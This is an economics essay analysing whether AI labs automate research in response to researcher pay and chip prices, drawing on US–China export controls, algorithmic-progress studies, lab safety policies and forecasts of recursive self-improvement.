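When AI can do half the tasks, it supplies ten times as much labour as the people do, but each researcher is worth 3.5 times as much as before. Coding no longer slows the lab down, so an extra person who can choose good experiments is worth a lot. A researcher's value keeps rising until AI can do around two-thirds of the tasks. After that, 100 people are more than enough for the remaining tasks, and their value falls back toward what it was without automation.

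*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing countries, has a similar result for ordinary workers. If σ between AI and labour is below 1, cheaper AI makes each worker more productive at the margin, so firms want to hire more workers. If σ is above 1, they want to hire fewer.

Pay may not follow the table, for several reasons. In the model, every researcher can do any task, but someone who is good only at writing code doesn't become more valuable when agents learn to write it. Pay could therefore rise steeply for people with good research judgement and fall for everyone else. Extra research may also be worth less to a lab the more research it already does. And pay rises only if labs compete for researchers, or if researchers can otherwise bargain for some of the value they add.

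A shortage of experiments would change the result more fundamentally. If agents can do all the thinking but experiments are hard to replace, chips become the scarce input. Researchers would then be worth less, and the extra value would go to chip owners. Rising pay for researchers alongside heavy use of agents would suggest that people are still the bottleneck, while falling pay and rising chip rents would suggest that experiments are. The evidence from 2026 is hard to interpret this way because customers' demand for AI also pushed up chip rents.

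Because automation may raise pay, the theory of induced innovation is also harder to test. If a lab's use of agents and its researchers' pay rise together, high pay may have led the lab to automate, or automation may have raised the pay of the remaining researchers. The order of events would help to distinguish these explanations, but only if the lab recorded when agents took over each task and how pay then changed for the people who used to do it.

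## Do labs that face different prices develop different technology?

Comparing labs that pay different prices makes it easier to separate cause from effect. The best available comparison is between the United States and China. American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, and researchers earn less there. If prices influence what labs invent, Chinese labs should put more effort into saving compute, and American labs into saving researchers' time.

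The chip export controls resemble the Mississippi flood and the end of the Bracero programme because the shortage came from outside. The US government imposed them for national security reasons, not because Chinese labs had learned to manage with fewer chips. But it targeted the country whose labs were most likely to catch up.

### What chips and researchers cost in China

The United States began restricting exports of advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2022. It still bars the two newest generations, but in 2026 it allowed sales of the older H200 in return for a quarter of the proceeds (China Money Network, *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*, 2026). Few H200s have arrived, and part of the shortage is China's own choice. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping them and that Beijing, which wants firms to use Chinese chips, held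 up about 600,000 in Hong Kong.

A server with Nvidia's B300 chips has a factory price of about $550,000 in the United States. *倒卖B300*, an investigation of Shenzhen's grey market by 财经杂志, reports that smuggled servers of this kind sold there for 5.5 to 7 million yuan (roughly $0.8 million to $1 million) in April 2026 and for over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) in October. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) found that sellers were asking five to six times the American price by late November.

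Researchers are cheaper in China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts junior researchers' pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The table uses these figures, with DeepSeek's pay set at the midpoint of $150,000. The middle column assumes that a Chinese lab can rent chips abroad at American prices.

| | American lab | Chinese lab that rents abroad | Chinese lab that buys smuggled servers |
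|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher's yearly pay | $350,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Price of a B300 server | $550,000 | $550,000 | $3 million |
| Servers that a year's pay would buy | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Relative to chips, a junior researcher is therefore between about 2 and 13 times as expensive in America as in China. The range is wide because Chinese labs get their chips in different ways. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese AI companies rent about 24% of their computing power abroad and get another 22% from smuggled chips, according to a South Korean news report (정, 2026, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Chinese chips are legal but scarce, and Kok and colleagues report that buyers such as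 DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest ones. For a lab in that queue, the shadow price of a chip is well above its list price.

Renting chips abroad is now much harder for Chinese firms. In November, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS (2026), issued a rule to stop them from getting around the controls by using chips remotely. Data centres outside China now need a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is about 750 H100 chips, according to 정.

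Within weeks, the rent on a B300 rose by about 18% in China relative to the United States. 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, reports that the Chinese rent rose by nearly 10% after mid-November, while the American rent fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. The American fall suggests that the shortage of early 2026 has eased, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus.

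### Methods that save compute

DeepSeek is the clearest example of a lab whose methods suit a shortage. American rules at first limited how fast chips sold to China could exchange data, so Nvidia made the H800, which calculates about as fast as an H100 but has slower connections to other chips. Slower connections leave chips waiting longer for data during large training runs, which spread work over thousands of chips. Some groups of chips handle different layers of the model and pass their results along, while others train copies of the model on different text and then combine what the copies learned. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and made up for the slower connections by improving both ways of dividing the work.

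A lab with ordinary H100s would have had less reason to do this work, so the shortage probably directed it. DeepSeek's other well-known methods fit this explanation less well. MLA reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text, and GRPO removes an extra model that reinforcement learning often trains alongside the main one. Both save compute, but a lab with plenty of chips would want them too. DeepSeek published all of this work before chip prices in Shenzhen rose sharply in 2026, so it was responding to the earlier restrictions.

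Other labs faced similar restrictions. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) found that Chinese labs used better software to train strong models on weaker chips that the controls still allowed, such as Nvidia's H20. It also found that major firms were still getting restricted chips, which makes it hard to know how much they depended on the software.

More recently, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) read the job openings at six companies for *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*. ByteDance wanted one engineer to make models run faster on Nvidia chips and another with experience of the Chinese chips Ascend and Cambricon. Z.ai's postings mention an image model that it trained entirely on Chinese chips, though it is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the company's largest model. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to train large ones from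 scratch. MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek are also hiring people to build or run their own data centres.

These are mostly signs of substitution. The labs are switching to other chips and suppliers, and inventing what they need to make the switch work. American labs also hire engineers to make models run faster, and Wu and colleagues don't compare how many such engineers each side employs.

If scarcity had made Chinese labs much better at saving compute, their models should score higher than others trained with the same amount of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested something close to this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning depends on its training compute, release date and developer. DeepSeek used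 compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, while Microsoft, which had plenty of chips, used it 60.5 times as efficiently as they did.

This is weak evidence against the simple claim that scarcity makes labs more efficient. Microsoft's models in this period were mostly small, and the estimates count learning from a larger "teacher" model as part of a developer's efficiency. The study also calculates compute from a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, which gives the number of operations a run needs but not the number of chips or hours. DeepSeek's work on slow connections reduced the hours without changing the number of operations, so the study's estimates would not reflect it.

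### Do American labs automate more?

Prices give Chinese labs less reason to use agents, because agents run on the scarce input and replace the cheap one. In the earlier example of a three-hour task, an agent saved money only if researchers cost more than about $210 an hour. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic costs about $175 an hour before stock pay, which is probably enough to pass that threshold. One at DeepSeek costs about $75. With the same agent at the same price, DeepSeek would do better to leave the task to the researcher. (A lab that runs its own cheaper model might reach a different answer.)

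There is better evidence about how much American labs automate their research than about how much Chinese labs do. OpenAI has published figures on how much its researchers use agents, but job postings are a poor substitute for such figures for Chinese labs. Five of the six companies that Wu and colleagues studied advertise work on coding agents, but they also sell these agents, so the postings don't show how much of the companies' own research the agents do. Even if American labs do automate more, they would probably do so at equal prices too, because they have better agents.

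Experience requirements are another possible clue. American labs ask for 5.5 years of experience on average and Chinese labs for 1.6, or 3.4 if we count only postings that state a number. A lab that had handed junior work to agents would want mostly experienced people. But Wu and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the Chinese government presses universities and employers to fill jobs through campus recruitment. Their data come from a single day in June 2026, so we can't tell from them whether the gap widened as agents improved.

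### Imitation, products and secrecy

Chinese labs may need less compute because they follow others. Once OpenAI had released o1, the first reasoning model, other labs knew that the approach worked and built their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of o1, though the figure for o1 is largely a guess. R1 took less compute both because DeepSeek used better methods and because it could skip failed experiments.

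A lab can also train on the answers of a stronger model, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of Claude's output. By comparison, DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass on R1's abilities to smaller models. Epoch AI tentatively thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability severalfold, but not enough to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Distillation is a sensible response to expensive chips, but it isn't induced innovation, because the lab saves compute by using a model that another lab has already paid to develop.

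Customers differ too. Z.ai earned almost three-quarters of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' own machines, according to Wu and colleagues, and such customers care a lot about how much hardware a model needs. MiniMax earned about 70% of its revenue in 2024 and 2025 from consumer products such as a companion app, which may not need the most capable model. A lab with these customers would want efficient models even if chips were cheap. (Then again, Chinese customers have to buy chips in the same tight market, so chip prices may also explain what they ask for.)

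The most serious problem is that American labs may have the same methods and keep them secret. DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail, while OpenAI and Anthropic publish little. American labs also have a motive to save compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so a method that saves 5% of compute is worth over ten times as much to Anthropic as to those two combined. Binswanger argued that the incentive to save an input depends on total spending on it, which gives Anthropic the stronger incentive here even though it pays less per unit of compute. Epoch AI also notes that the Transformer (the design behind nearly all language models), scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of chips.

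A better comparison would be between labs in the same country. The American institute Ai2 has far less compute than OpenAI, and export controls are not the reason. Its Olmo 3 model outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. That fits the idea that scarcity encourages efficiency, but the training again included distillation.

Export controls may have had a stronger effect on the firms that make chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. These findings show how much the firms invented, but not which input their inventions saved.

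The evidence from this comparison is weak. It is observational and covers about ten labs, which also differ in their customers, the laws that apply to them, their access to better models and their willingness to publish. No statistical method can separate the effect of prices from so many other differences with so few labs. The H800 work is a believable case of a shortage directing one engineering project, but the evidence does not show that Chinese labs save more compute overall than they would have with cheap chips.

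The November rule may allow a better test, since it affects Chinese labs unequally. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues expects Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they rent data centres, while Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have their own. So far, the visible responses are delays and a search for other chips, but new methods would take longer to appear. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to over a year if it loses access to foreign data centres, and 方 reports that the largest firms are moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese suppliers.

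### Progress that depends on growing compute

Prices may also have shaped what all labs invented over the past decade. The largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, so researchers had much more reason to look for algorithms that do well with a lot of compute than for ones that do well with a fixed amount.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that progress did take this form. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this by replacing components of a small modern model with older versions and measuring how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. The changes they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold reduction in total. Adding generous estimates from other studies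 for what they couldn't test, such as better data, still gave less than a 100-fold reduction.

They then trained models of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, grows with scale. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls in proportion to C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. The old design then needs compute proportional to C^(b/a) to match the new one, so the saving is:

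compute saved, as a multiple = a constant · C^(b/a − 1)

If b is 20% larger than a, the multiple rises by 58% each time training compute grows tenfold. By extrapolation to the training runs of 2023, switching to Transformers saves a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling, which better balances model size and training data, saves another factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360. Transformers and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

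The study extrapolates very far. The largest Transformer in its scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and a frontier model has thousands of times more. The result is also sensitive to how well researchers could have made LSTMs scale, and the study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Cunningham and colleagues say it shows "conclusively" that progress has favoured large scales, which seems too strong.

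In an appendix, they work out what such a bias could mean. The usual model of AI progress is C = A · T, where C now stands for capabilities, A for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute. Better algorithms then always help, even if compute never grows. The extreme alternative is:

C = min(A, T) · T

With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capabilities from 50 to 100, but raising A further does nothing. If AI works this way, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon have better algorithms than they could use.

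Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the bias may result from growing compute rather than a law of nature, because labs had no incentive to find algorithms that would work best if compute stayed scarce. The table compares two invented methods that cost the same to develop.

| Size of the training run (today = 1) | Compute saved by method A | Compute saved by method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 2 times |
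| 10 | 3 times | 4 times |
| 100 | 3 times | 8 times |

A lab that expects its runs to grow tenfold within two years should develop B, while one that expects no growth should develop A. An observer who saw only the first lab would conclude that algorithmic progress needs growing compute, even though the lab had chosen that kind of progress.

This is Hicks's argument applied to algorithms. It is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The pattern it explains consists largely of two changes, Chinchilla scaling and the Transformer. Chinchilla scaling fits the argument well, since only people planning very large training runs would study how to balance model size and training data. The Transformer fits less well, because Google's researchers introduced it in 2017 as a translation model, and its advantage at today's scale may have been luck.

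Past trends could therefore mislead forecasters in either direction. The trends may be too optimistic for a lab with fixed compute, because some measured progress comes from old inventions that save more as training runs get bigger. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of Transformers with no new ideas, trained on ever more compute, would appear to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM. That would look like an elevenfold gain over five years, but the gain would be zero without growth in compute. Limits on compute would also make it harder to discover methods like B, which look unimpressive in small tests.

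But the trends may be too pessimistic if labs could make another kind of fast progress but have never needed to. There is a hint of this in small models, which developers have a reason to improve because they are cheap to run. Mertens and colleagues found that the training compute major developers needed to reach a modest test score fell 50-fold in about two years. Some of that drop probably came from larger teacher models, though, and a lab with fixed compute couldn't keep building larger ones.

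Even Chinese labs haven't had to work with fixed compute. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected their computing power to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later, of which 2.8 million would be abroad. If they lost all the compute abroad and the rest of the forecast held, they would still have 6 million, 30% more than at the end of 2026.

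## Do labs automate research to save on pay, or for other reasons?

A lab might want to automate its research even if researchers were cheap. To judge how much researchers' pay matters, we need to compare what the lab would save on pay with everything else it could gain from automation.

Pay is most likely to matter when agents are new. The first agents able to do a whole professional job may need so much computing power that only a limited number can run at once. Their owner would use them to replace the most expensive employees, and AI researchers are among the best paid in any industry.

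Suppose such an agent costs $200 an hour and works as fast as a person. It saves $300 an hour if it replaces a researcher who costs $500, but loses money if it replaces a programmer who costs $100. If the agent's cost falls to $50, replacing the programmer saves $50 an hour. But replacing the researcher then saves $450, nine times as much, so the lab would still automate research first as long as chips are scarce.

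Current use of agents fits this pattern. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day in October, or about $300 per working hour. People who use Anthropic's business product for something other than coding average under $75 a month (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). But differences in pay explain only part of the gap, because writing and testing software takes far more tokens than most office work, and researchers don't pay for the tokens they use.

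Labs may also automate AI research early for reasons unrelated to pay. An agent's bad idea usually leads only to a failed experiment, whereas a surgeon's can kill someone. AI research also doesn't require a licensed human, as many professions do. Labs know this work better than any other, and they have years of their own code and experiments to train agents on.

### The larger market for ordinary work

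Epoch AI's Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary jobs. They estimate that formal research and development, private and public, accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, while better equipment accounted for about half. Employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so an AI system that could do both would have far more work available outside research. And a firm that pays for research keeps only part of the benefit, because other firms learn from it.

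Erdil and Barnett also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They went through 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The other four involve work such as preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. They argue that by the time AI can do all of a researcher's job, it will be able to do most other jobs as well.

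The medical example is a poor guide to AI labs, where experiments run on computers and agents can start them without doing any physical work. Coding, a large part of an AI researcher's job, was also among the first professional work that agents could do. But Erdil and Barnett are probably right that the abilities needed for research overlap with those needed for other work. An agent that can manage a long research project, use ordinary software and coordinate with colleagues could do many other office jobs, and its developer would want to sell it for those.

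The figures measure the value of research to the whole economy, while a lab cares about its own profits. A lab can use a better training method in its next model and keep the details secret, so it probably captures more of the benefit than most firms that do research. The 20-to-1 ratio therefore understates how attractive research automation is to a lab.

### How much could a lab save?

Anthropic might save about $0.5 billion a year if agents let it do the same research with half as many researchers. If half of its 5,300 employees are researchers who cost $1 million a year each, its research payroll is about $2.65 billion, and halving it would save $1.3 billion. If each remaining researcher used $2,400 of agents a day for 250 working days a year, the agents would cost $0.8 billion at list prices.

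That estimate could be too low. If all 5,300 employees counted as researchers and cost $1.5 million each, the same calculation would give a net saving of $2.4 billion.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third. That increase was twice the first estimate of annual research payroll.

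The table compares the possible gains, assuming that Anthropic keeps half of any extra revenue after paying for compute and the cloud companies' share. Research compute is assumed to cost $12 billion a year, double the earlier estimate for the first half of 2026. The last row shows the gain if Anthropic sells agents that do a tenth of the work of one million programmers, who cost $150,000 a year each, and charges half what that work costs now.

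| Possible gain | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Half as many researchers, after paying for agents | $0.5 billion |
| The same, with the higher payroll estimate | $2.4 billion |
| The same research with 10% less compute | $1.2 billion |
| A better model that raises sales by 10% | $3.4 billion |
| Agents sold to do a tenth of the work of a million programmers | $3.8 billion |

A model that raised sales by less than 2% would be worth as much to Anthropic as the saving in the first row. Between the second and third quarters, sales grew by that much about every four days. Better models were only one reason for this growth, but even a small part of it would be worth more than the saving on pay.

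Saved pay could still justify some spending on automation. The net saving would cover about 4% of Anthropic's research compute bill in the first row and about 20% in the second. That is enough to adapt an existing agent to the company's research, but probably not to develop a frontier model for the purpose. The company has to recover most of the cost of a frontier model from customers.

### Research agents as a by-product

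Anthropic's history suggests that research automation is partly a by-product of the agents it sells. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that the company's employees copied short pieces of code out of chatbots from 2023 to 2025. Coding agents then began to edit whole files, and agents now run code and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic sold chatbots and coding agents to customers in the same years.

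Improvements for customers also make internal research cheaper. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. If a lab that spent $0.8 billion a year on research agents got the same reduction, it would save about $0.3 billion a year without any project to automate research.

The customers who pay for this development may already be buying because of high wages, but the wages are those of their own employees. Anthropic had about 250 customers who had each spent over $10 million in the previous year, more than 1,900 who had spent over $1 million, and more than 11,900 who had spent over $100,000. These thresholds alone imply revenue of at least $5 billion, about twice the first payroll estimate. Not all of it came from coding agents, but it shows how easily a market outside the lab can outweigh the lab's own demand. (This is the market-size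 effect in Acemoglu's theory.)

Some work, however, aims to automate research itself. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company wanted a "true automated researcher" by March 2028 (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*). OpenAI has since reached its earlier goal of a research intern and kept the March 2028 date for the full researcher.

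Leaders of other labs have made similar predictions. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might be one or two years from building its next generation by itself. In May, Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the same month that all the leading labs were "quite focused" on AI that improves itself. None of them mentioned researchers' pay in these statements.

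### Speed and the fear of falling behind

Labs most often cite speed as their motive. Favaro and Clark write that delegating AI development to AI "is speeding up our work". In its prospectus, Anthropic connects this speed to its survival as a business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets "closing the loop", the stage at which AI builds its own successors, as the company's core business plan. In his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't reach that stage.

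A prospectus is meant to help sell shares, so it is not a neutral account of a company's motives. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) mentions the sceptical view that the warnings about self-improving AI are advertising. A company also has good reason not to tell employees that it wants to spend less on them, so its silence about pay is weak evidence of its motives.

Labs' spending is better evidence. A lab that mainly wanted to save money could keep its research at the same level and cut its budget. But Anthropic's compute bill nearly quadrupled in a year. A model that Tadepalli takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt helps to explain why a lab would spend more as it automates. In the model, software progress is proportional to

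(research labour)^0.55 · (research compute)^0.45

Here labour includes both people and AI. If agents double the amount of labour, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast, or twice as fast if the lab also doubles its research compute. Agents therefore make extra chips more valuable, so a lab that wants faster progress buys more chips.

It is easy to overstate how much agents speed up research. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues that the share falls below 50% once we count the extra research compute the company had reason to buy.

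Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior positions had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as agents spread. Managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement. Junior employees are presumably cheaper than senior ones, so this looks more like a response to what agents can do than an attempt to replace the most expensive people first.

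### Too few people, and people who might leave

A lack of money doesn't seem to stop Anthropic from hiring more researchers. Its $132 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover the $2.65 billion annual payroll for about fifty years. If there are too few of the people it wants, or they won't leave their current employers, higher offers will bring in few of them.

This shortage is itself a price effect, because it raises a researcher's shadow price (the value to the lab of one more researcher) above their pay. If 100 more researchers improved Anthropic's models enough to raise sales by 1%, they would be worth $340 million a year, or $3.4 million each, under the table's assumptions. An agent that did the work of one of them would also be worth $3.4 million a year, even though a researcher's pay is only $1 million.

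The payroll calculation therefore understates the incentive to automate. But scarce researchers are worth more than their pay largely because faster research brings in sales, so adding this extra value to the value of speed would count much of the same benefit twice.

Labs also have reason to worry about losing their researchers. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that many employees joined because of its safety mission, and that some might leave if they came to think the company wasn't living up to it. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. A lab that relies less on its staff would have less to fear if they disagreed with it.

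This motive is also partly about prices. If a departure costs a lab $3 million in lost work and one researcher in ten leaves each year, turnover adds $300,000 to the yearly cost of each researcher. But managers may also dislike the influence that hard-to-replace employees have over company policy, regardless of what their departure would cost. Neither the prospectus warning nor the letter shows that a lab has automated anything for this reason.

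### Secrecy

Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, so a lab that replaces some of its researchers with AI agents might find it easier to keep its methods secret from competitors.

Labs care about secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it redacted much of METR's evidence because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That shows that Anthropic values secrecy, but not that it builds agents to keep its research secret. Agents also create new risks, since someone who steals a model that can do research gains that ability as well as the lab's existing research.

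Secrecy is a motive for automating research that has little to do with researchers' pay. If a lab could hire unlimited excellent researchers at today's salaries, more people could reveal its methods, and the motive would become stronger. The table shows how each motive depends on prices.

| Motive | What would weaken it | Is it an effect of researchers' price? |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on pay | Lower pay | Yes, through the market price |
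| Too few able people | More people with the right skills | Yes, through the shadow price |
| Speed against rivals | Less competition | Only where more people would also bring speed |
| Staff who may leave | Replacements who are easy to find | Partly |
| Secrecy | Rivals who gain less from leaks | No |
| Selling agents | Lower pay for customers' employees | No, it depends on other people's pay |

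Speed is the hardest motive to classify. If a lab could test twice as many ideas by hiring twice as many people, then to go faster it would want more researchers, and it would turn to agents because researchers are scarce. But some work can't be divided among more people. An agent can notice overnight that a training run has failed and restart it, or read a long program in a minute, which helps even a lab that has all the researchers it wants.

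### What holds labs back

Labs can also use the compute that runs agents for other work, the most profitable of which is serving customers. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, which helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million. An additional agent has to be worth the price of such short-term compute, or the sales the lab gives up to run it, even if most of the lab's chips cost less.

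Employees' attention is also scarce. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic worked about six hours for every hour employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now build tools to monitor agents instead. Higher pay doesn't remove this limit, because it also makes checking more expensive.

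Anthropic has also made safety commitments that depend on how far automation has gone. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out precautions for increasingly capable models, includes a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways the company can reach it. A model could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers "at competitive cost", or the pace of progress could double, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration likely.

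The first test depends directly on relative input prices. Suppose a model could do the work of Anthropic's whole research staff for $3 billion a year. Against a research payroll of $2.65 billion, that cost might not count as competitive. If pay rose by a fifth, the payroll would be about $3.2 billion, and the same model would be cheaper than the staff. A change in salaries or chip rents could therefore decide whether a model meets the threshold, even if its abilities and the risks they create stay the same.

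Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold through the second test, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold.

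Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop automating. The company plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans to test more thoroughly whether its models behave as intended. These precautions add to the cost of using agents, as checking their work does.

In its amended prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it doesn't intend to let Claude design and improve frontier models by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible, IT之家 reports. The company is considering a policy change that would keep people in control of frontier development. Such a rule would preserve some human jobs whatever the relative input prices, although a lab could satisfy it with far fewer researchers than it has now.

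Competition makes labs less willing to slow down voluntarily. In *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Anthropic wants labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company won't slow down alone. In its safety policy, Anthropic separates what it will do itself from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. This is consistent with labs automating more to compete with rivals on speed than to save on pay. A lab that automated only to reduce its payroll would lose little by waiting a year, whatever its competitors did.

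Law could bind all the labs at once. Fist and colleagues propose that the government define which kinds of automated research are too risky. Labs that crossed that line would have incentives to move compute and staff to serving customers or to making automated research safer. A lab that kept running the restricted agents would forgo those incentives, so the agents would be more expensive even if chip rents stayed the same.

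Based on his results, Tadepalli favours rules that restrict research compute instead. Such rules would raise the shadow price of the chips that agents use, making researchers cheaper relative to agents. But experiments use the same chips, and a lab that kept its researchers would have less compute to test their ideas.

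## How would price-driven automation change forecasts of recursive improvement?

People who forecast recursive improvement want to know when AI will take over AI research, and whether progress will then keep speeding up without more people or chips. If expensive researchers lead labs to automate sooner, the predicted date for AI taking over research should be earlier. The forecast of whether progress keeps speeding up changes only if prices also affect how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next one. In most of the leading models, labs automate whatever AI can do without comparing its cost with employees' pay, so these models can't show either effect.

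### What determines automation in the models

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, introduced a framework that later forecasts followed. In it, AI trained with more compute can do harder tasks, so automation spreads as training runs grow. The "FLOP gap" measures how gradually this happens. It is the difference, in factors of ten, between the training compute AI needs to start mattering to the economy and the training compute it needs to do every task.

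Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds on this framework. The share of tasks that AI can do rises by the same amount each time effective compute grows tenfold. If AI starts with 10% of tasks and needs 10,000 times more effective compute to do them all, each tenfold increase adds 22.5% of all tasks. GATE also includes an imaginary planner for the whole economy, who chooses how much to invest in chips and research, how large a model to train and where to use it. The planner puts AI to work on a task only if the benefits exceed the costs.

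Costs matter most for tasks slightly beyond the reach of the largest model. The planner can still automate such a task by letting the model compute for longer, up to a limit. The running cost is then proportional to

(training compute the task needs / training compute of the largest model)^m

If m were 1, a task that needs three times the training compute of the largest model would cost three times as much to run. The planner might accept that cost if chips were cheap, but people would keep doing the task if chips were expensive. However, GATE has a single labour force for the whole economy, so it doesn't capture the effect of a shortage of AI researchers in particular.

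Other models leave out labs' decision to automate research because they start after it has been made. A March 2025 analysis by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, for example, starts when AI can do all AI research. The pace of progress then depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts at the same point. A lab replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies the amount of thinking by 900. The central estimate is that software progress at first becomes eight times as fast. Davidson and his co-author Tom Houlden give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten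 years would. They assume σ between thinking and experiments is 1. In this scenario, the lab does not weigh the value of the extra thinking against the cost of the chips it runs on.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work out what r implies for the pace of AI progress. Their central estimates of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, within about a year and a half AI would be advancing ten times as fast as it does now.

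In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which advances in one kind of research aid others and economic growth funds more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of other research makes growth infinite within six years. They find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent this as long as automation spreads fast enough. Prices could affect how fast it spreads, but the simulation takes the extent of automation as given.

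| Model | What determines how much AI automates |
|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 framework | Mainly training compute |
| GATE | Training compute, and a planner's comparison of costs and benefits |
| Forethought's two 2025 models | Nothing, because they start from full automation |
| Davidson and colleagues | Shares that the modellers choose |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | The level of AI technology |
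| Cunningham and colleagues | Not modelled; one number measures how research responds to better AI |

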